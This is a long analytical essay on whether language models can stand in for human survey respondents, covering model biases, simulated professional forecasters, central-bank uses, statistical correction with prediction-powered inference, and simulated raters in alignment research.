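Larger models make fewer human mistakes on questions that have a right answer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, 100 times each. Ten were about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, and six were about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the belief questions rationally, while the later and stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally. On the preference questions, more advanced models tended to answer more like humans. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

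A forecasting task produced the same pattern. Bini and colleagues showed models a series in which each value depends on the last,

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t−1) + shock,

and worked out from the forecasts what persistence, ρ, a model was assuming. People usually assume more persistence than there is. So did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the larger models of the same generation came close to the true value.

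If this trend continues, better models will be worse stand-ins for people on questions where people's beliefs are mistaken. Stock forecasts are a partial exception, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than any of the 12, still extrapolated from past S&P 500 returns. A model can calculate the answer to a textbook probability question, but it can't determine the right forecast from a list of returns.

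Models can also make biased choices while their stated beliefs stay nearly accurate. In Zheng's *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), models saw an irrelevant image before choosing between a safe and a risky asset. Pleasant images made the risky choice 16.8 percentage points more common, but the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. A survey that collected only these estimates would have missed the effect.

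Models differ more from people in markets. Since the 1980s, economists have run laboratory markets in which participants trade an asset that pays dividends for a fixed number of rounds. Anyone can calculate what it is worth, but prices often rise far above that value and then crash. Thomas Henning and colleagues (2025) replaced the participants with language models, which mostly traded near the calculated value and produced only weak bubbles. Chen, Green and colleagues cite that work among the evidence that models can be more rational than people when choosing risky assets. Such markets would be of little use for studying how bubbles form.

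Models are also optimistic when they talk to investors. In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026) had a model reply to posts on r/wallstreetbets, a forum for amateur traders. The model's replies were more bullish than the human replies to the same posts. Instructing the model to answer as a professional investor narrowed the gap but did not close it.

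### Which biases recur

Extrapolation from recent returns is the best-documented human bias in language models. It appears whether models are given headlines or plain numbers. It also appears in models from several companies and in tests on periods after their training data ends. Overconfidence and optimism about shares also recur, but the overconfidence was milder than in people, and the optimism depends on what the prompt contains.

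Studies have not established that models under-react to new information, and the newer evidence leans against any single tendency. GPT-4.1 generally reacted less than households did to information from the Federal Reserve. But GPT-5.4's optimism swung more than CFOs' did, and the leading models of 2026 overestimated households' responses to changed circumstances. Models also don't consistently react more to losses than to gains. GPT-4o reacted more to bad economic news than to good news, but more to recent gains in share prices than to recent losses. Bubbles and basic probability errors mostly disappear in stronger models.

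Most of the 2026 papers on these biases tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the list may be out of date. A researcher who needs a particular bias in a synthetic survey should first run the two regressions on both the model's answers and people's, and compare the size of the coefficients.

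## Professional forecasters: an accurate forecast or a faithful answer?

Researchers who simulate households usually judge a model by how closely its answers match those of real households. Those who simulate professional forecasters often praise a model for forecasting the economy better than the professionals did. More accurate forecasts may be useful, but they count against the model as a stand-in, because a stand-in has to make the same mistakes as the experts.

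Write y for the outcome, h for the expert's forecast and a for the model's. Then

a − h = (a − y) − (h − y),

so the gap between the two forecasts is the difference between their errors. A perfect model would make no error of its own and would therefore differ from the expert by the whole of the expert's error. Between 1999 and 2023, the median professional forecast of US unemployment four quarters ahead missed by 0.94 percentage points on average. A perfect forecaster would have been that far from the experts.

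### Beating the experts

Researchers have reported since 2023 that models can beat professional forecasters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2023) asked PaLM, a now outdated Google model, to forecast US inflation as if it were answering each Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2019 to early 2023. They used no personas, sent each prompt 509 times and averaged the replies. The average squared error was 3.0 for the model and 5.7 for the professionals, and most of the difference came from forecasts made in 2021, when inflation rose sharply.

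PaLM did better largely because, unlike the experts, it did not predict that inflation would return to normal quickly. On average, the professionals forecast that inflation would close almost half of the remaining gap to its normal level every quarter, while PaLM forecast that it would close about 1%. The experts' belief that the surge would fade quickly was wrong, but a survey in 2021 needed to record it. PaLM's accuracy was also unreliable, because its training data covered the whole period and its error rose to 5.8 at a temperature of zero, slightly worse than the professionals'.

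*Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed simulation of this survey. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the answers anonymously but thanks most participants by name on its website. The researchers looked these people up and recorded their education, employer, job title, country of origin and public appearances. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then answered as each forecaster in every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompt also contained economic data as they stood at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The model forecast the survey's 23 variables for the current quarter and the next four.

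| Average error of the median forecast | Current quarter: model | Experts | One quarter ahead: model | Experts | Four quarters ahead: model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation (points) | 1.84 | 1.98 | 2.36 | 2.14 | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| Unemployment (points) | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate (points) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
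| Real GDP ($ billion) | 91 | 126 | 170 | 209 | 524 | 568 |

For unemployment and GDP, the model's advantage was largest in the current quarter, at 18% and 28%, and shrank to 3% and 8% four quarters ahead, although Hansen and colleagues emphasise its advantage at medium and long horizons.

Some of the other comparisons are unusable. The outcomes used for core PCE inflation, a measure of underlying price rises, go as low as −28%. Inflation never fell that far, and the figure probably reflects a change in the index's base year. For the GDP price index, the model and the experts both missed by about 22 points on an index that averaged 92, yet the model counts as more accurate in at least 98% of surveys.

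The Treasury bill forecasts show most clearly how an accurate forecast can differ from a faithful answer. While the Federal Reserve held interest rates near zero after the financial crisis, experts kept forecasting that rates would be higher in a year. The model's forecasts stayed near zero until the Fed began raising rates in 2015. The model's forecasts were closer to what happened, but they would have misled a central bank that used them to learn what experts expected.

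Joan Paredes of the National Bank of Slovakia raised the same issue when discussing *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* at a Banco de España conference. Paredes (2025) asked whether the aim was to reproduce the experts' expectations or to be more accurate, and observed that the model's median seems to over-react to news, whereas the experts' median under-reacts.

### What the human medians contribute

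Hansen and colleagues describe an expert's forecast as

h(i,t) = f(x(t), z(t)) + Δ(i,t),

where x is public data, z is what experts know that no dataset contains, and Δ is the error of forecaster i. The model has x. Last quarter's human median gives it a hint of z, and since it makes different errors from people, it can avoid much of Δ. A faithful copy would need to reproduce Δ.

The personal profiles are supposed to reproduce some of that error, because a forecaster's background may explain a habitual bias. If they did, adding them should make the forecasts less accurate. Instead, removing them raised errors by 14% on average for the current quarter, though the change was not statistically significant for most variables. Paredes asked why the profiles should help at all.

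To measure what each input adds, Hansen and colleagues removed the profiles, then also the current data, and finally the human medians. In a separate test, they asked the model to recall the actual value for the quarter. The table gives errors for the current quarter relative to the full prompt.

| Relative error | No profile | No profile or data | No profile, data or medians | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
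| Real GDP | 1.15 | 1.37 | 7.57 | 38.04 |
| Unemployment | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Treasury bill rate | 1.09 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 0.91 |

They report that omitting the medians raises GDP errors by 53% to 757%. The upper figure should be 657%, since the error grew to 7.57 times the original. Both figures also include the effect of removing the profiles and the data. Compared with the previous step, removing the medians multiplied the GDP error by 5.5 for the current quarter and by 1.4 four quarters ahead. By then the medians were the only numbers left in the prompt, and without them the model had to guess the size of the economy. The experiment does not show how much the medians add when the prompt includes current data.

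The medians made little difference for inflation, unemployment and the Treasury bill rate, but the model did suspiciously well without them. Given only the date and the question, it missed the current unemployment rate by about 0.35 points (1.12 × 0.31), compared with 0.38 for the experts. To get that close with no data in the prompt, it must have drawn on its training text, which covers the whole period.

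Hansen and colleagues argue against leakage by pointing out that errors were on average 16 times larger in the recall test than in the forecasts. The average is that high mostly because the model recalled GDP and its components poorly. For unemployment, consumer prices and Treasury bills, recall was about as accurate as forecasting, so the test cannot rule out leakage for the variables that matter most to central banks.

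The four surveys of 2024 provide a better check because they came after the model's training data ended, but the prompt presumably already contained the official figures for 10 of the 22 variables. The model's error for current-quarter real GDP was $0.12 billion in an economy of about $23 trillion, compared with $118 billion for the experts, and its error was zero or nearly zero for nine other variables from the national accounts. Among the remaining 12 variables, the experts were more accurate on nine and the model on one, with two ties. Two quarters ahead, the experts were more accurate on 17 of 22. None of these differences is statistically significant with so few surveys, and Paredes called the 2024 results comparable and asked for more evidence.

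A forecasting method can beat the panel without imitating it or using a language model. *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts*, a Bank of Canada paper, models how slowly professionals update their forecasts and uses those forecasts to produce better ones. The resulting squared errors are 50% lower than those of the survey average. Paredes therefore suggested comparing the simulated panel with conventional statistical models that also receive the past medians.

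### Does the simulated panel disagree like the real one?

Hansen and colleagues have described the spread of their panel's forecasts in different ways. An abstract on John Horton's website lists dispersion across forecasters among the human properties that the panel replicates, and an abstract from January 2025 reports close alignment with the distribution of human predictions. The full draft of February 2025 reports significant differences that vary by variable, horizon and quarter. Graham and colleagues describe the simulated distributions in this work as visibly more concentrated than the human ones in most of the quarters and variables shown.

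In the draft, the standard deviation of the model's forecasts is 0.14 points larger than the experts' for the Treasury bill rate four quarters ahead, and 0.04 points larger for inflation. These differences do not clearly support the more favourable description, because each variable and horizon has a single figure for all 25 years. That figure was apparently calculated from all quarters together, which would mix disagreement between forecasters with movement over time.

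Suppose that forecasts of the Treasury bill rate vary between quarters with a standard deviation of 2 points, about as much as the rate itself did. Within a quarter, the experts' forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the simulated ones only 0.02, a disagreement ratio of 0.1. The pooled standard deviations are

√(2² + 0.2²) = 2.010 and √(2² + 0.02²) = 2.000.

The disagreement has shrunk by nine tenths, but the pooled figures differ by only 0.01. The model's pooled figure can be larger just because its forecasts swing more from quarter to quarter, as its short-term inflation forecasts did.

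The more direct evidence is in charts of individual forecasts for four quarters: early 1999, the third quarter of 2008, the second quarter of 2020 and early 2023. Hansen and colleagues point to some near-perfect matches, such as the one-quarter-ahead forecasts of unemployment and GDP in 2008, and to clear mismatches elsewhere. Four chosen quarters out of 100 cannot establish that the simulated panel reproduces the disagreement among human forecasters, so that claim goes beyond the published evidence. Graham and colleagues' reading also fits better with other work, including that of Lin and colleagues, whose simulated experts gave more uniform answers than real ones.

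Some of the simulated spread would come from random sampling rather than disagreement, because Hansen and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 1. In the PaLM study, 509 replies to the same prompt, with no personas, had an average interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of 0.35 points. Repeated answers to one prompt can therefore look like disagreement among forecasters.

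### 2,368 economists with nearly the same forecast

*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) simulated the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks about inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area, and measured the spread of answers within each round. GPT-4o answered 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025 as each of 2,368 economists. These personas came from PersonaHub, a public collection of some 370 million invented biographies, and were not modelled on the survey's participants. The prompts also included the ECB's latest press release and recent economic figures. For comparison, the researchers ran 100 prompts per round without a persona.

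The model's median was about as accurate as the experts'. In the rounds up to 2023, the two had the same average error in half of the 16 comparisons. The largest gap was for GDP growth two years ahead, where the model missed by 0.6 points and the experts by 0.9. In the six rounds after the model's training data ended, neither was consistently better. The model missed current-year inflation by 0.10 points and the experts by 0.01, but the model's error on current-year unemployment was smaller by 0.05 to 0.15 points.

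Personas did not measurably improve accuracy. The average difference in error between prompts with and without them was 0.01 points, well within what chance could produce. Iadisernia and Camassa see a partial conflict with Hansen and colleagues, but the two results are similar, since removing the American profiles also made little difference.

The two panels' spreads were very different.

| Standard deviation within a round (points) | This year: model | Experts | Next year: model | Experts | Long term: model | Experts |
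|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.030 | 0.164 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| GDP growth | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.048 | 0.257 | 0.018 | 0.300 |
| Unemployment | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.046 | 0.296 | 0.024 | 0.582 |

These figures imply disagreement ratios of about 0.16 to 0.24 for this year and next, and 0.04 to 0.06 for the long term. For most variables and horizons, at least the middle half of the 2,368 personas typically gave exactly the same number. The experts disagreed more about the distant future than about the current year, while the personas disagreed less. A central bank that used the model to check whether experts' long-run expectations were diverging would find almost complete agreement even if they were.

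The choice of personas probably contributed to the low spread in forecasts. The researchers kept only neutral biographies and rejected those with a point of view, such as an economist "optimistic about the potential for economic growth", which removed the personas most likely to give unusual forecasts. All the personas also read the same press release. The test without personas measured accuracy, so it does not show whether the little spread that remained came from the biographies or from the temperature, which was again 1.

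A persona that describes relevant experience may affect forecasts more. Stevanovic (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, studied why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021 and found that "experienced" and "young" professional personas produced significantly different forecasts. The comparison assumes that leakage affects both personas equally.

### Three aims and how to measure them

A researcher may want to forecast the economy, forecast what experts will say, or reproduce their disagreement. Success at one can mean failure at another, so each needs its own measure and benchmark.

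| Aim | Compare the model with | Measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the economy | What happened | Average error on dates after the training data end | A statistical model with the same data and past medians |
| Forecast what experts will say | The next survey's median | Average distance from that median | The previous survey's median for the same future date |
| Reproduce disagreement | Individual answers in the same round | Disagreement ratio for each round, and whether the same people stay high or low | Repeated answers to one prompt without a persona |

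Most of the evidence on simulated professionals concerns forecast accuracy. On faithfulness to the experts' answers, Hansen and colleagues show that the model's medians usually move with the experts', but their prompt contains the previous medians, and copying those would also produce a close match. They do not test whether the model predicts the new median better than the previous one does. Graham and colleagues explicitly aimed for faithful answers when they simulated finance chiefs.

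For the third aim, a faithful panel would need consistently better and worse forecasters as well as the right spread. Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that participants in the ECB survey differ systematically in how well they predict, both on a single variable and across variables. Random variation between replies cannot produce such differences.

Graham and colleagues note that Hansen's team couldn't give each persona that person's own past answers because the forecasters were anonymous. But the Philadelphia Fed's data include codes that let researchers follow an anonymous forecaster from one survey to the next. A researcher could prompt the model with the past forecasts under one code, without a biography, and compare its answer with the next forecast under that code. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) finds simulations most reliable when they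 draw on data from the same survey, which is a reason to expect this to work better than richer biographies.

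## Using generated expectations in economic policy

Economists have proposed using synthetic respondents to try out survey questions, test central bank messages, fill gaps between survey waves, and stand in where no survey exists. Trying out questions requires little accuracy from the model, because staff can fix a confusing question before anyone relies on an answer. Standing in for a missing survey requires accurate averages, spread and group differences, with no human answers to check them against.

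### Questions and messages

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, treat piloting and design checks as exploratory work, separate from estimating what a population thinks, which in their view always requires human answers. If a model's replies suggest that two answer options overlap, staff can check this themselves. But a sensible reply doesn't show that people will understand the question. A model trained on economics textbooks can interpret "prices in general" as an index, while a shopper might think of the price of coffee. A pilot used to decide how many people to interview also needs the right spread of answers, which models usually don't produce.

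A model whose forecasts are always a percentage point too low can still be useful for testing a central bank's messages, because the bank compares forecasts before and after each message. But the model must get the size of the reactions right and rank the messages correctly by their effect. If the bank wants to address particular groups, the model must also reproduce the differences between their reactions. Zarifhonarvar tried 18 messages on two models, and different messages worked best on each.

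Governments could use models in the same way to try out a tax rebate or a change in unemployment benefits. But on such tasks, the best model that Huang and colleagues tested was only modestly more accurate than a forecast that nobody would respond to the policy. That is a weak baseline, since such policies are meant to make people respond.

### Indonesia's discontinued survey

Bank Indonesia, the country's central bank, stopped its household survey of inflation expectations in early 2020 because of the pandemic. In *Effects of Information Treatments on Household Inflation Expectations in Indonesia*, a paper for a research network of the Bank for International Settlements, three of the bank's economists, Utama, Andina and Oktavia, simulated a replacement survey. They described 5,400 invented households to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with 180 for each quarter from the start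 of 2018 to mid-2025. Each description gave an age, sex, education, income and province, and scores out of ten for financial literacy, exposure to economic news and willingness to take risks.

Each persona forecast inflation over the next twelve months, received one of five messages or none, and then forecast again. The messages gave the latest inflation rate, the inflation target, the bank's interest rate decision, a summary of the news, or a "full policy context" that combined the first three with economic growth, the exchange rate and the outlook. Before the messages, the groups' average forecasts ranged from about 4.4% to 4.9%, above actual inflation. Utama and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

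| Change in forecast compared with no message (points) | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, holding traits equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy context | −1.32 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Latest inflation rate | −1.05 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Inflation target | −0.98 | −0.79 | −0.50 |
| Interest rate decision | −0.51 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| News summary | −0.44 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Utama and colleagues conclude that the full policy context is best at anchoring expectations and that the two models agree. The table supports the first conclusion for GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini reacted less, and the news summary had no effect on it. Which message worked best on Gemini depends on the column of the table. Messages were assigned to personas at random, so controlling for traits should hardly change the results, and for three of the messages it doesn't. The estimates for the other two are almost exactly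 swapped, so one of the published tables probably has two rows in the wrong order.

The advice about audiences has a more serious problem. Utama and colleagues conclude that urban, male and financially literate households respond more to information. But they measured the response as the change in a persona's forecast, and the messages lowered forecasts. The coefficients on these traits are mostly positive, which means a smaller response. For example, the full policy context lowered men's forecasts by 0.21 points less than women's, and more literate personas also lowered theirs by less. A bank that followed this conclusion would aim its campaign at the simulated groups that reacted less.

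### What can be checked without a survey

Bank Indonesia's old survey overlaps with the simulation only in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic and the inflation peak of 2022. In those two years, real households' expectations moved more than the simulated ones. For later years, Utama and colleagues compared the simulation with a survey of retailers, who may not think like households. They acknowledge that the personas' first forecasts seemed insensitive to the state of the economy.

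The first forecasts rose around the start of 2022, as inflation picked up. The first prompt gave only the persona, the quarter and some general facts about Indonesia, with no economic figures. The rise must have come from what the model had learned about that period in training, even though it looks like a realistic reaction. The prompts that Utama and colleagues print also contain no date restriction.

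A researcher without a human survey can rerun the simulation with new personas, reword the prompt, try other models and add an irrelevant message as a placebo, which the Indonesian study lacked. These checks can expose a bad simulation, but they cannot establish that the average is right, that people disagree as much as the personas do, or that real households would lower their forecasts by 1.3 points.

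Agreement between models is also weak evidence, as Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan explain in *Large Language Models*, because different models learn from overlapping text and so tend to make the same errors. The paper sets out two conditions for using generated data. The first is that there is no leakage. To test for it, the researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 word for word. When they told it to ignore information from after each bill was introduced, it still completed 330.

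The second condition applies whenever a model's output takes the place of a measurement, as in a simulated survey. Unless the model reproduces the human answers without error, the researcher needs a validation sample of real answers for a random subset of the cases. A nearly accurate model is not enough, because small errors can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose women expect inflation to be half a percentage point higher than men do. A model that underestimates every woman's answer by half a point and overestimates every man's by the same amount would show men expecting higher inflation than women.

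Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label news headlines as good or bad for a company, using nine prompts, and then related the labels to the company's share returns. The estimated relationship changed in size, statistical significance and even sign depending on the model and prompt. Without human labels, nobody could tell which estimate to believe.

A researcher could avoid the problem by treating the model's answers as the object of study. Ludwig and colleagues think this may be defensible for concepts that nobody knows how to measure, though it leaves the interesting question unanswered. Researchers can measure household expectations by surveying households, so this defense doesn't apply to them. Bank Indonesia could test its simulation against a few hundred household interviews.

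### Correcting many synthetic answers with a few human ones

Rectification is the simplest case of a method that statisticians call prediction-powered inference. The tuned form, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026) use in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* to work out how many people a study needs, also sets how much weight the model gets:

estimate = H + λ × (S − s).

H is the average answer of the n people interviewed, s is the average of the model's answers for the same people, and S is the average of its answers for N other people from the same population. When λ is 0, the model's answers have no effect, and when λ is 1, the formula reduces to simple rectification.

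Suppose the people interviewed expect inflation of 5.9% on average, while the model predicts an average of 3.6% for them and 3.5% for the population. The sample then seems to contain slightly too many people of the kinds who expect high inflation. With λ at 1, the estimate is 5.9 + (3.5 − 3.6) = 5.8%. The model's predictions are more than two points too low, but that error is in both of its averages and cancels out.

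Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, τ that of the model's answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and the model's answer for that person. The variance of the estimate is

(σ² + λ²τ² − 2λρστ)/n + λ²τ²/N.

If synthetic answers are unlimited, N is so large that the last term vanishes. The remaining part is smallest when λ = ρσ/τ, and substituting this gives

variance = σ²(1 − ρ²)/n.

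The model's spread, τ, has dropped out, so collapse doesn't harm an estimate of the average, because λ stretches the model's answers to compensate. The model's usefulness depends on how well it predicts which people give high answers.

Compared with the σ²/n of interviews alone, this gives the effective sample of n/(1 − ρ²) used earlier. With 1,000 interviews and an assumed correlation of 0.05, near the top of the range that Anesti and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, the effective sample is 1,000/(1 − 0.05²), or about 1,002.5 interviews. At that correlation, a synthetic panel of any size adds the equivalent of only two or three interviews.

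The result is much better when the prompt contains people's past answers. With the full prompt, the model of Graham and colleagues explained 37.5% of the variance in finance chiefs' optimism, which makes 1,000 interviews as informative as 1,000/0.625, or 1,600. But that percentage pools answers from many quarters, so it partly reflects how well the model tracked changes in optimism over time, which doesn't help to distinguish between people in a single wave. When Graham and colleagues measured the fit separately for each quarter, it ranged from close to zero to above 90%. Across their whole panel, the slope within quarters was 0.58 and the model's spread was about three quarters of the executives'. Multiplying the two gives a correlation of about 0.43, so the model explained roughly a fifth of the variance within a typical quarter, compared with 27% when all quarters are pooled. The figure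 of 1,600 probably overstates the gain for a single wave because it is also based on pooled quarters.

The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of people with past answers. A researcher can invent any number of personas, but only panel members have past answers. When the pool is limited, ρ² shrinks to ρ² × N/(n + N). If a panel has 2,000 members with past answers and the bank interviews half of them, the 1,000 interviews are worth about 1,230.

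Tuning λ can also make estimates from very small samples worse, because the researcher has to estimate the best λ from the same interviews. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that, for normally distributed data, the tuned estimate beats the plain human average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.03 for 1,000 people and 0.10 for 100. A model with a correlation of 0.05 would thus slightly improve a survey of 1,000 people and slightly worsen one of 100.

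### Gains in practice

Tests on real surveys have found small gains. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* used 100 human answers to correct estimates from small language models on three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the four ways of generating answers missed the true averages by 35% to 86%. Correction with λ, the weight on the generated answers, fixed at 1 removed much of the bias but made the estimates far less precise, cutting the effective number of interviews by 32% to 43%. Tuning λ removed nearly all the bias, but the estimates were only as precise as 101 to 107 interviews would give without a model.

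The variance formula predicts the loss with λ at 1 for a model whose answers vary as much as people's do but hardly correlate with them. At a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 1.9 times that of the interviews alone, so 1,000 interviews combined with the model would be only as precise as 526 without it. Using the simplest correction with a weak model may therefore be worse than not using the model.

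Wei and Zhu ran a larger test with 83 questions from two US surveys, one on opinions and one on health. They built the synthetic respondents from census data on more than three million Americans, using only traits such as age, education, occupation and income. The language models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the average gain in the effective number of interviews.

| Source of the predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
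|---|---|---|
| Statistical methods trained on earlier waves | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical methods trained on the same wave | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

In the opinion survey of 3,544 people, the best language model's predictions helped about as much as 100 extra interviews would have. Gains were generally smaller for differences between groups than for averages. The predictions were most useful for facts closely tied to a person's circumstances, such as self-rated health or home ownership. Household inflation forecasts depend little on such circumstances, so they are probably harder to predict.

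Language models have an advantage when a survey question is new, because statistical methods need past answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, compared with 0.46 for a statistical method trained on 1,000 respondents and 0.49 for the same method trained on 5,000. A central bank could therefore use a language model for the first waves of a new question and switch to a statistical method once it has enough answers to train one.

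The correction can also guide how a bank divides its interviews among questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) shows that, when synthetic answers are plentiful, precision depends on the variance left after correction. Suppose a bank can afford 1,000 human answers across two questions whose answers vary equally, and a model explains 4% of the variance on the first and 49% on the second. The standard rule divides the answers in proportion to the remaining standard deviations, so the first question gets about 580 and the second about 420.

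*LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a method that queries a model many times for each person and trains a small network to predict the human answer from all the replies, which together contain more information than a single reply. This cut the uncorrected model's error in predicting individuals' answers by up to 71% on a test of school pupils, and by 24% and 27% on two surveys. The method provides no guaranteed margin of error, so a central bank could not use it alone to decide whether expectations had really moved.

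None of these methods repairs a bad human sample. If people who worry about prices refuse to be interviewed, the correction adjusts the synthetic answers to match those of the people who agreed. Wei and Zhu add that the survey and the census data must describe the same population and measure people's traits the same way.

### Between two waves

A central bank that relies on a quarterly survey can go weeks without new household data after energy prices suddenly rise. To fill that gap, a language model has to predict how much the average expectation has changed since the last survey, but the synthetic finance chiefs exaggerated such changes.

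*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports a direct test of a simulator called ConsumerSim. The researchers registered their plan in advance, surveyed Americans in three waves, and checked whether the simulator had predicted whose sentiment would change over eight weeks. The analysis held each person's first answer fixed, because people with unusually high or low answers tend to drift back towards the middle on their own. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.089, higher than in 999 of 1,000 placebo runs that swapped predictions between similar people. The predictions were also slightly more accurate than assuming no change.

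The simulator therefore had some real predictive power, but very little. A correlation of 0.089 explains 0.8% of the variance, so adding the simulator's predictions to 1,000 interviews about changes in sentiment would give about the same precision as 1,008 interviews. The correlation was 0.11 among people who followed economic news at least weekly and near zero among the rest, so a simulator that works from the news predicts little about people who do not follow it.

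Shopping may affect some people's inflation expectations more than headlines do. Anesti and colleagues warn that central banks that focus on core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, risk overlooking a rise in expectations caused by grocery and energy bills. A synthetic panel given the latest grocery prices could alert a bank to such a rise. But GPT-3.5 gave food prices about twice as much weight as the public does, so the bank would need human answers to judge how seriously to take the signal.

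### Risks of relying on the model

A central bank that tests a synthetic panel only on averages could miss a growing minority of households with extreme expectations. Suppose the share of households that expect inflation of 10% or more rises from 10% to 15%, while the median expectation stays at 3.5%. With 1,000 interviews in each wave, the standard error of the five-point rise is about 1.5 points, so the survey would detect it. With 100 interviews in each wave, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the rise could easily be due to chance. Adding synthetic respondents that never expect inflation of 10% or more would not reduce either error.

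The model can also change. Ludwig and colleagues cite work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change. A bank that follows a synthetic series could mistake such a change for a shift in public opinion. The bank can avoid this by storing an open model whose weights stay fixed, though the model's knowledge then becomes outdated. When the bank replaces the model, it can run the old and new ones side by side for several survey waves.

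Correcting each wave with human answers gives better protection. Ludwig and colleagues point out that corrected results estimate the same quantity whichever model and prompt produced the synthetic answers. Correction also makes it harder for a researcher to get a welcome result by trying different prompts.

Human survey data may become scarcer. Wei and Zhu observe that large samples and high response rates were already getting harder to sustain, and a cheap substitute gives survey organisations another reason to cut back. Yet the statistical methods are trained on past human answers, the most accurate prompts include such answers, and every correction needs new ones. The gains measured so far justify only small cuts. With a 2.8% gain in effective sample size, a survey of 973 people that uses a model is as precise as one of 1,000 without it, while a bank that halved its sample to 500 would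 have the precision of about 514.

Wei and Zhu also cite warnings that AI-generated answers threaten the integrity of surveys. If people have a chatbot fill in an online survey, part of the validation sample is synthetic too, and the correction would count the chatbot's errors as public opinion.

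## Using simulated respondents in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act on people's values and intentions. Much of it depends on asking people what they want, which is slow and expensive, so synthetic respondents appeal to AI developers for the same reasons they appeal to central banks.

### Raters, users and the public

In training on human feedback, people usually compare two replies to the same request. A simulated rater is a language model that makes the comparison in their place, sometimes with a persona or written rules about what makes a reply good. In tests, a simulated user is a model that plays a patient, pupil or customer, so a developer can run thousands of conversations with the system without recruiting anyone. Developers can also ask synthetic respondents how the public would want a model to behave, for instance whether a chatbot should give an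 opinion on abortion.

Errors in simulated responses probably matter most when the responses are used to train a model. Readers misled by a bad synthetic survey can still compare it with other evidence, but a simulated rater's choices change the model directly, so a preference missing from the ratings can also go missing from the model's replies.

### What expectation surveys can test

Questions about values often offer only a few options, so researchers can't measure how far apart people are. Expectation surveys ask for numbers, so researchers can check whether a synthetic panel's answers have the right centre, spread and extremes. New waves also arrive every month or quarter, so researchers can test a model on answers given after its training ended.

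Many of these surveys also question the same people more than once. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters prefer the less popular of two replies. When asked again, only about 30% of them would repeat that choice if it was random, but nearly all would if they hold a different view. A panel survey can separate the two cases, but one round of ratings can't. Rillo found that much of the disagreement in the New York Fed's inflation forecasts is lasting, so a model that fails to reproduce it is missing more than noise.

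The economic results apply only partly to alignment research. A model may give every persona a similar inflation forecast partly because it learned the official figure in training, but there is no official figure for how blunt a chatbot should be. Collapse in inflation surveys is therefore a good reason to check simulated ratings for collapse, but it doesn't show how much to expect. Research on people's opinions, choices and reactions provides more direct evidence.

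### Copies of particular people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment cited by Kinzinger and Hartmann and reported it in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Predictions based on about 500 of each person's earlier answers were hardly more accurate than predictions based on demographic facts. The earlier answers covered personality, abilities, economic preferences and other traits. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and had GPT-4.1 answer as each of them. To score accuracy, they divided the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

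| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

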